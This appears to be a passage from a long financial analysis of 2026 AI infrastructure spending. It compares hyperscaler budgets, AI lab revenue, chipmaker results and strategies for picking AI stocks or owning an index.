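| What is counted | Yearly rate | Main problem |
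|---|---|---|
| AWS's AI business (July) | $25 billion | covers one company |
| AWS's and Microsoft's AI businesses (July and April) | $62 billion | leaves out Google, Oracle and advertising |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales (third quarter and end of September) | about $118 billion | leaves out the hyperscalers' own AI products |
| One year's growth at Google Cloud, AWS and Azure | about $157 billion | includes ordinary cloud services and payments from AI labs |

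Adding these rows together would count some money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $58 of it on AWS compute, the two companies have $158 of revenue between them, although the bank spent only $100. Some of the labs' revenue also comes from technology companies. Microsoft, for instance, rents compute to the labs and paid to use Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own products, though it was considering cheaper alternatives.

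Counting only what the labs' customers pay avoids most of the double counting. If OpenAI also spends 58 cents of each dollar on compute, which no public accounts can confirm, sales of $118 billion would pay for about $68 billion of compute a year. That is about 40% of the roughly $170 billion a year that the AI part of the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending would have to earn under the earlier illustrative assumptions. The actual share is lower, because the labs also rent from Oracle, SpaceX and smaller providers, and some of what they pay is for older data centers.

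The labs' customers don't yet pay enough on their own to justify the 2026 budgets. Other cloud customers, the hyperscalers' own AI products and better advertising have to supply most of the difference. The labs' sales would also have to grow about two and a half times to cover the difference, which looks possible given how fast Anthropic has grown, but the 2027 budgets are even larger.

### Are AI companies like airlines?

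Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI boom, thought AI might never be very profitable even if many people used it. In a Financial Times article on June 25, he compared the business to airlines, which he described as "hobbled by small margins, intense competition, high expenses" and as reliant on equipment made by others. Marcus argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, all do much the same thing, so their makers have to compete on price while spending heavily on data centers.

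The headline of Ma (2026), *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, applied the airline comparison to hyperscalers, but the passages Ma quoted from Marcus were mainly about language models and the companies that build them. The comparison fits those companies better. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was about −3%. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, it was only 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Google Cloud and AWS had margins of 36% and 39%.

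The evidence is mixed on whether customers see cheaper models as good substitutes. Ma reported that more American companies were using cheap Chinese models, and Microsoft was considering one, DeepSeek, for a Copilot agent. Anthropic's price cuts also suggest competition. But Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which suggests they didn't think a much cheaper model was just as good. They might still switch once the cheaper models improve.

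AI companies also differ in how much they depend on others for equipment. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips. Anthropic rents three kinds of chip from competing suppliers, which gives it some bargaining power, but it still has to rent or buy nearly all of its equipment.

Data centers can't sell an idle GPU hour later, just as airlines can't sell an empty seat after takeoff. Suppose an hour of GPU time costs its owner $3, of which $2 pays for the machine and $1 for electricity and staff. When compute is scarce, the owner might charge $4. When there is too much, any price above $1 is better than leaving the machine idle, even if it doesn't cover the cost of the machine. Competitors have the same incentive, so prices can fall a long way before anyone switches machines off.

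Competition could still erode the cloud companies' wide 2026 margins, which they earned during a shortage of computing capacity and before depreciation had caught up with their spending. They have some protection that airlines lack, because moving years of data and software off AWS is much slower and more expensive than booking with another airline. They have less protection when their customers are AI labs, which already rent from several clouds and can move new work to the cheapest.

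Chips also lose value faster than aircraft. Marcus raised this problem with optimistic comparisons to the railroads, whose tracks stayed useful after investors had lost money. A surplus of AI chips might therefore end sooner than a surplus of planes, since owners would retire old chips within a few years. But owners would also have less time to wait for demand to recover.

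## Picking winners: how the companies differ and how the choices fared

If customers pay enough for only some of the new data centers, a few builders could still do well, and investors could try to own just those. On July 26, Wittenstein and Vlastelica of Bloomberg News described a market moving toward such choices. They wrote that investors had for years rewarded lavish AI spending as long as revenue rose, and that this deal was now "suddenly breaking down." Some investors had become selective much earlier. In January, Fortune (2026) called stock picking among the Magnificent Seven "crucial," because most of the seven had done worse than the S&P 500 in 2025.

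The case for picking winners runs as follows:

1. Shares in AI companies no longer rise together.
2. Not every company that builds data centers can earn its money back.
3. Evidence available today shows which companies will.
4. Investors should therefore own those companies and avoid the rest.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, which is that share prices don't already reflect the evidence.

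### How separately the shares move

The companies' returns have differed. Bloomberg's Magnificent Seven index rose 25% in 2025, compared with 16% for the S&P 500, but Fortune attributed the whole lead to Alphabet and Nvidia. J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated that Alphabet's shares outperformed Meta's by 125 percentage points over the year to June 8, 2026. It also found that pairwise correlations among the American hyperscalers, which measure how consistently two shares move in the same direction, had reached new lows. MoneyWeek's *Is the party over for the Mag 7?* reported a similar decline across the Magnificent Seven.

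A wide gap between two shares' returns doesn't mean their correlation is low. If one share moves 2% whenever another moves 1% in the same direction, their correlation is 1, but one may end the year far ahead. Investors have to pick the better share to benefit from a wide gap, but a low correlation helps even those who can't tell which is better, because the two shares are less likely to fall at the same time.

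That protection has been weakest when investors worried about AI spending. Between late January and mid-February, Microsoft and Amazon each lost more than 16%, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta fell 13% and Alphabet 11% from recent highs. In June, six of the Magnificent Seven fell and Tesla ended roughly flat, Euronews (2026) reported. On July 23, the day after Alphabet announced its larger budget, an index of the seven dropped 4.8%, its worst day since April 2025, although Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple had not yet published their results.

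Bad news about one spender can therefore hurt the others. Oracle revived doubts about the whole industry's spending in June when it raised its spending plans and said it would sell shares to help pay for them, according to UBS's *Volatility in AI and tech do not derail the investment thesis*. The companies' shares do diverge over a year, but investors who spread their money across several spenders in 2026 had little protection in the worst weeks.

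### Room for several winners

History gives some support to the claim that not every builder can succeed. UBS's *What past tech waves can teach us about AI market leadership*, published on June 1, argued that lasting profits have tended to move from infrastructure to the platforms built on it, and that losses fall unevenly when a spending boom fades. Brian Barbetta of Wellington Management, which manages about $1.3 trillion, told Reuters in August that there would "absolutely" be fewer winners than players today (Masoni, 2026).

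A shortage of customers may leave no winners, though. Suppose five companies each need $100 billion of new revenue a year and customers spend only $300 billion in total. If the money divides evenly, each company gets $60 billion and none earns enough. If three companies take it all, those three succeed and two fail. An even split is more likely where customers can move work to the cheapest seller, as AI labs can, while a few companies are more likely to take most of the money where switching is hard, as with data stored in a particular cloud.

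All five could also succeed if customers spend enough. Alberto Conca, chief investment officer of a Swiss wealth manager, estimated that AI revenue must grow between fivefold and thirteenfold to justify current spending plans. If AI revenue doubled every year, as Google Cloud's revenue just has, fivefold growth would take a little over two years and thirteenfold growth nearly four. A server that lasts six years might still pay for itself in the first case, but in the second it would earn too little for most of its life.

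The companies have not faced this test so far because compute is scarce. Growth sped up in 2026 at Google Cloud, Azure, AWS and Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, and none of them had to take customers from the others. The claim that some builders will fail is plausible, but it applies to a time when supply has caught up with demand.

### The spenders side by side

The table compares the four hyperscalers and Oracle using their latest results. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its budget and cash flow cover different months.

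| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | $195–205 billion | about $170 billion | about $220 billion | $135–145 billion | about $70 billion, plus customer prepayments (year to May 2027) |
| Free cash flow, third quarter | −$9.1 billion | $18.6 billion | −$33.5 billion | −$2.1 billion | −$5 billion (June–August) |
| Revenue growth in a year | 103% (cloud) | 48% (Azure) | 39% (AWS) | 26% (advertising) | 121% (cloud infrastructure) |
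| Backlog | $568 billion | $677 billion | $578 billion (AWS) | – | $664 billion |
| Outside funding | share sale of up to $84.8 billion | $25 billion borrowed | $67.0 billion of long-term debt in six months | $24.9 billion of bonds in the second quarter; $95 billion share sale planned | at least $65 billion of shares and debt in 2026 |
| Shares in June | −6% | −17% | −12% | −11% | −35% |
| Shares after July results | −7% | +9% after hours | rose | −4% after hours | – |
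| Shares after October news | −12.6% | +2% to +4% after hours | −7% after hours | rose after hours, then −5% | +10.7%, then −8.8% five days later |

All five have turned to outside financing, and only Microsoft still has cash left over after its capital spending. All five have yet to record most of the depreciation on their new equipment. The four with large backlogs depend on the same few AI labs, so an investor who moved from Microsoft to Oracle or Amazon would still be betting on OpenAI's ability to pay.

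Which company looks strongest depends on what an investor measures. Oracle is growing fastest but has the weakest finances. Alphabet gains the most new cloud revenue for each dollar it spends, while Microsoft has the most cash left. Amazon has the largest cloud business but also the largest deficit. Meta has the smallest budget of the four hyperscalers, but it has no contracts showing that customers want what it is building.

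Professional investors also disagree about which measure to use. The fund manager American Century recommended comparing each company's spending with its free cash flow and revenue, and checking its balance sheet, an approach that favors Microsoft. UBS preferred companies that can turn AI into products people keep using and paying for, which could favor Alphabet or Meta because both already have billions of users.

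In August, *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) quoted Mike Wilson, chief American equity strategist at Morgan Stanley, who named "execution, monetisation and operating leverage" as what would separate future leaders from companies that merely spend heavily. A company has operating leverage when its profit grows faster than its revenue because some of its costs stay fixed. The October results allow a rough check of this. Google Cloud's operating income about tripled in a year while its revenue doubled, and AWS's rose roughly 55% on revenue growth of 39%. Meta's rose only 11% on revenue growth of 26%, even excluding its legal charge.

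Google and Amazon pass this test and Meta fails, but Google's result covers only its cloud division. Investors can only buy shares in Alphabet as a whole, and its total operating income slipped between the second and third quarters because the rest of the company earned less.

### What the spring evidence predicted

After the April results, investors rewarded Alphabet and punished Meta for spending on a similar scale. *Same Capex, Different Denominators*, a newsletter article, attributed the difference to whether signed contracts backed the spending, and used this as a simple test of good AI spending. It argued that Alphabet was building to fill such contracts, whereas Meta was building on a theory about future products.

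The rule predicted Alphabet's cloud business well. Cloud growth rose from 63% to 103% in two quarters, and the backlog grew by more than $100 billion. By July, Bloomberg was reporting that investors saw Alphabet as the group's biggest AI winner. But its shares fell sharply after both the July and October results.

Microsoft's shares did the opposite. In late July they were down 21% for the year, the second-worst performance in the Magnificent Seven. By early November they had risen about 34% from their level just before the July results, leaving them up roughly 6% for the year. An investor who chose between the two companies by cloud growth in July would have picked the shares that then did worse.

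A share's return depends on how results compare with what investors expected. Suppose two companies are each expected to earn $10 a share, and investors pay $300 for the one they admire and $150 for the one they doubt. A year later the first earns $12 a share and the second $11. If investors now value the first at 22 times its profit and the second at 18 times, the first share falls 12% to $264, even though that company earned more, and the second rises 32% to $198.

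Something like this happened to Microsoft. Bloomberg put its price at 19 times expected profit in late July, and Reuters put it at 24.6 times on August 17. Meta's multiple rose from about 14 to 17.6. If both agencies calculated expected profit the same way, investors became willing to pay nearly 30% more for each dollar of Microsoft's future profit within about three weeks. Good results helped, but much of the increase must have been relief, because nobody could have learned enough about a data center's lifetime earnings in that time to justify it.

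#### Predicting who runs short of cash

Using filings up to March, Epoch AI estimated when each company's capital spending would overtake its operating cash flow if recent trends continued. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, and Amazon's was doing so. Alphabet's would follow around the first quarter of 2027, Meta's around the third quarter of that year and Microsoft's around the third quarter of 2028.

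The companies have crossed into deficit in the predicted order so far, but sooner than predicted. Alphabet crossed in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters early, and Meta in the third, a year early. Quarterly figures fluctuate, so one deficit doesn't establish a trend, but both companies expect to keep spending heavily.

This helps a lender judge which company will need money next, but it is a weaker guide to which one will earn back what it spent. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative just as its cloud business was doing better than ever. Microsoft's is still positive, although Azure adds less revenue per dollar of capital spending than Google Cloud does.

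The shortage of compute makes the remaining evidence hard to interpret. When customers rent almost all the capacity a cloud company can install, efficient and wasteful data centers both fill up. Masoni reported that some of the world's largest asset managers were already asking which companies could keep increasing their profits once the shortage ended.

Richard Clode, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, expects the advantage to go to companies that control both the computing capacity and the software that helps customers choose among AI models. He named Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and said Amazon was one of his fund's largest bets. He expects these companies' profits and cash flow to start growing faster than their capital spending between late 2027 and 2028. Investors will have to wait at least a year to check that prediction. Until then, they can see which companies have better finances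 or faster growth, but that isn't enough to tell which will win.

### Chipmakers and Micron's results

Instead of trying to pick which builder would succeed, some investors bought the companies that sell to all of them. On June 22, as technology shares fell, a portfolio manager told Bloomberg that the outlook for stocks tied to AI infrastructure spending was "tremendous," Semafor reported. Three days later, Ben Reitzes, head of technology research at Melius Research, advised clients to buy chip shares while they were down and avoid the hyperscalers until the payoff was clearer, according to *Buy the chip dip, skip hyperscalers* (Cooper, 2026).

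Reitzes spoke the day after Micron, a memory-chip maker, reported quarterly revenue of about $41.5 billion and a gross margin near 85%, which left about $35 billion after the direct cost of making its goods. (Edwards (2026), in *Micron drives global tech stock rally*, gave revenue as $50 billion, which may be Micron's forecast for the following quarter.) Micron's shares rose 16% in overnight trading, and share prices rose across Asia and Europe.

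Investors had been nervous before June 24 about whether the hyperscalers were still buying, and Micron's results showed that they were, at very high prices. But the results couldn't show that the data centers earn a good return, because Micron's sales are its customers' costs. Every dollar that Micron gains from a higher memory price is a dollar that Microsoft or Amazon must earn back from its own customers. If anything, Micron's gross margin of 85% makes it harder for the companies building data centers to earn a good return.

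Such a margin also exposes Micron to falling prices. If memory prices halved while Micron sold the same number of chips at the same cost, its revenue would drop to about $21 billion and its gross profit would fall by nearly 60%, from $35 billion to less than $15 billion. Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners told Bloomberg in July that margins as high as those in memory were "impossible to maintain" for long.

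High margins attract new supply. Micron raised its capital budget for the third time in a row, to more than $25 billion, and its South Korean competitor SK hynix announced plans to raise $29 billion from American investors. Shares in the Chinese memory maker ChangXin rose nearly 500% on July 27, their first day of trading in Shanghai. Shares in Micron and SK hynix fell. Subhani called that reaction excessive because ChangXin did not yet make high-bandwidth memory on a commercial scale and the general shortage was likely to last until at least 2030.

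#### From doubling to a 17% loss

Chipmakers were by far the better choice in the first half of 2026, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 101% and the Magnificent Seven lost ground. Haran Segram of New York University pointed out in *The AI Trade the S&P 500 Didn't Own* that investors who owned the whole S&P 500 mostly missed this gain, because Nvidia was the only supplier to the AI boom among the index's very largest companies.

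Many suppliers did well even in June. INDmoney's *AI Funders vs AI Suppliers* reported gains of 15% at SK hynix, 13% at Micron and 12% at the chip manufacturer TSMC. Those figures are approximate, since the same page shows smaller losses for Amazon and Meta than more reliable outlets reported. But Nvidia, the most important supplier, fell that month. An analyst quoted in Hargreaves Lansdown's *The one question that will shape the AI trade* (2026) thought the rewards would keep moving between groups and that "right now" they were with the memory makers.

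Then the index lost 17% between the end of June and July 24. An investor who had put $100 into chip shares at the start of the year had $201 at the end of June and still had about $167 on July 24. An investor who followed Reitzes's advice and bought at the end of June had $83 left of every $100 and needed a 20% gain to break even. The index had moved 5% or more on 17 days in 2026, matching its highest count since 2008, while the S&P 500 had not moved that much on any day that year.

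Part of the explanation is how shares respond to growth. Masoni (2026) reported in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that some investors were quietly preparing in mid-July for hyperscaler spending to grow more slowly. In August TrendForce expected the nine American and Chinese companies it tracks to spend $886.7 billion in 2026, up about 90%, and about $1.3 trillion in 2027, up 47%. Both increases are a little over $400 billion. A chipmaker whose sales followed this spending would add about as much revenue in 2027 as in 2026, but its growth rate would fall by about half. If investors had priced in another year of 90% growth, its shares could fall in a year of record sales. TrendForce has since raised both forecasts, but they still imply slower percentage growth in 2027.

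Bret Kenwell, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said investors didn't necessarily need the hyperscalers to keep the AI rally alive. That was true of share prices in the first half of the year, but the suppliers' businesses can't do without the hyperscalers for long, because the hyperscalers place most of the orders. A hyperscaler can disappoint its shareholders for years while its suppliers prosper, but if it responds by building less, the suppliers lose first.

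### Apple's small budget

Unlike the hyperscalers, Apple avoided large spending on AI and paid model developers to provide the technology in its products. By July 24 its shares had gained 15% that month and 23% for the year, which made it the largest single contributor to the S&P 500's rise. Bloomberg described buying Apple as the counterpart to betting against the heavy spenders.

Apple's small AI budget gave its shares only limited protection in June. They closed at a record $315.20 on June 2 and then fell more than 10%. Over the whole month they lost less than the shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but more than Alphabet's. Because Apple was spending relatively little on AI, its loss suggests that many investors were also selling large technology companies generally. Apple's shares more than recovered their June loss in July. Budgets seem to have mattered more that month, when Alphabet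 reported its first cash deficit.

The AI boom also raises Apple's costs, because its computers and tablets need the same memory chips that data centers have made scarce. Apple has raised prices on MacBooks and iPads, which will pass the cost on to buyers if they accept the increases. Otherwise, its profit margin will shrink.

Owning Apple is therefore mostly a way to avoid betting on an AI winner. Apple will have little to write off if the data centers prove unprofitable, and it may be able to rent AI more cheaply. But if the data centers prove very profitable, Apple will have to buy an essential technology from companies that can charge a lot for it. The July price mainly reflects how much investors would pay to avoid this uncertainty.

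### From August to November

The market recovered quickly from its July losses, which had left the Nasdaq 10% below its June peak on July 29. Good results at Microsoft and Amazon persuaded many investors that demand for compute was still strong. Barbetta said Wellington had bought more hyperscaler shares. But SpaceX's shares fell after it published its first results as a listed company on August 4. The results beat analysts' estimates, but investors were put off because the company had spent more than $18 billion in one quarter, mostly on AI computing. Unlike Microsoft, SpaceX had no large, established cloud business from which investors could judge what such spending might earn.

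Whether chipmakers or hyperscalers were the better choice depended on when an investor bought. By August 17 the Philadelphia index was up 75%, ahead of all four hyperscalers, but it was still down about 13% from its level at the end of June.

Noah Weisenberger, chief American equity strategist at BCA Research, recommended a different pairing that month, buying hyperscalers and betting against neoclouds. Neocloud shares had risen much further, with CoreWeave up around 50% and Nebius more than 200%. The trade makes money if hyperscalers do better than neoclouds, even if both fall. Weisenberger argued that neoclouds carry more debt and charge high prices that may fall as new supply arrives. Because his choice takes into account what would happen in a surplus, it is sounder than one based only on this year's growth, but it can lose a lot of money while the shortage lasts.

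On September 14 chipmakers fell while hyperscalers gained. This would make sense if investors thought the hyperscalers might slow their purchases and keep more of their cash, though a single day proves little. The pattern did not last. In late October, *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (Khanna, 2026) reported that shares in all four hyperscalers had fallen over the past month and that the selling had spread to chipmakers and cloud providers.

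On October 29 Alphabet fell 12.6% while most companies in the S&P 500 rose, so investors were clearly judging one company. The next day they sold much more widely. The Nasdaq fell more than 3.5%, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), and the S&P 500 had its worst day since June. Intel lost 28.6%, its largest fall since 1974, according to headlines collected on Fortune's *tech stocks* page. Its shares had multiplied almost sixfold in the year to June, making it one of the most successful choices of the boom.

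Oracle's shares lost all of their October 28 gain within five days, an especially clear example of the danger of quick judgments. Later in November, Anthropic's share sale let the public invest directly in a leading AI lab. Shareholders profit if the lab does well, whichever cloud company serves it, but they have no second business to rely on if it doesn't.

### Owning the whole index

Many of the people who recommend picking shares selectively are paid to pick them. *AI moves into the real economy* (Adams, 2026) argued in June that the AI boom was spreading to more industries and favored a selective approach. Adams wrote it for T. Rowe Price, a fund manager that charges clients for selecting shares. The case for being selective may still be right, but such a firm is likely to make it in almost any market.

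John Lamb of Capital Group, another large fund manager, was more cautious about choosing between chipmakers and hyperscalers. "It's about having both in your portfolio," he told Reuters. He noted that a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to go from construction to revenue. An investor who owns both loses less if profits move from chipmakers to hyperscalers, as they would if memory prices fell. Owning both doesn't help if customers stop paying for AI, because both groups would suffer.

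An ordinary S&P 500 fund was a reasonable alternative, gaining 8.3% in 2026 by July 24 while the Magnificent Seven lost 3.7%. Ben Carlson of Ritholtz Wealth Management, whom Edwards quoted in June, found that the other 493 companies were beating the seven by a wide margin and suggested that AI spending might be helping the rest of the market at the hyperscalers' expense. Segram is right that index investors missed most of the chipmakers' gains, but they also didn't have to choose between Alphabet and Microsoft in June or sell Micron before July.

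The index still carries a lot of AI risk because its largest members include all four hyperscalers and Nvidia. Investors who want less of that risk have to reduce those holdings deliberately. Brad Warden, the Nomura portfolio manager, held Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon in July and expected the spending to pay off. He told Bloomberg that the decision came down to "what pain you're willing to endure" while waiting.
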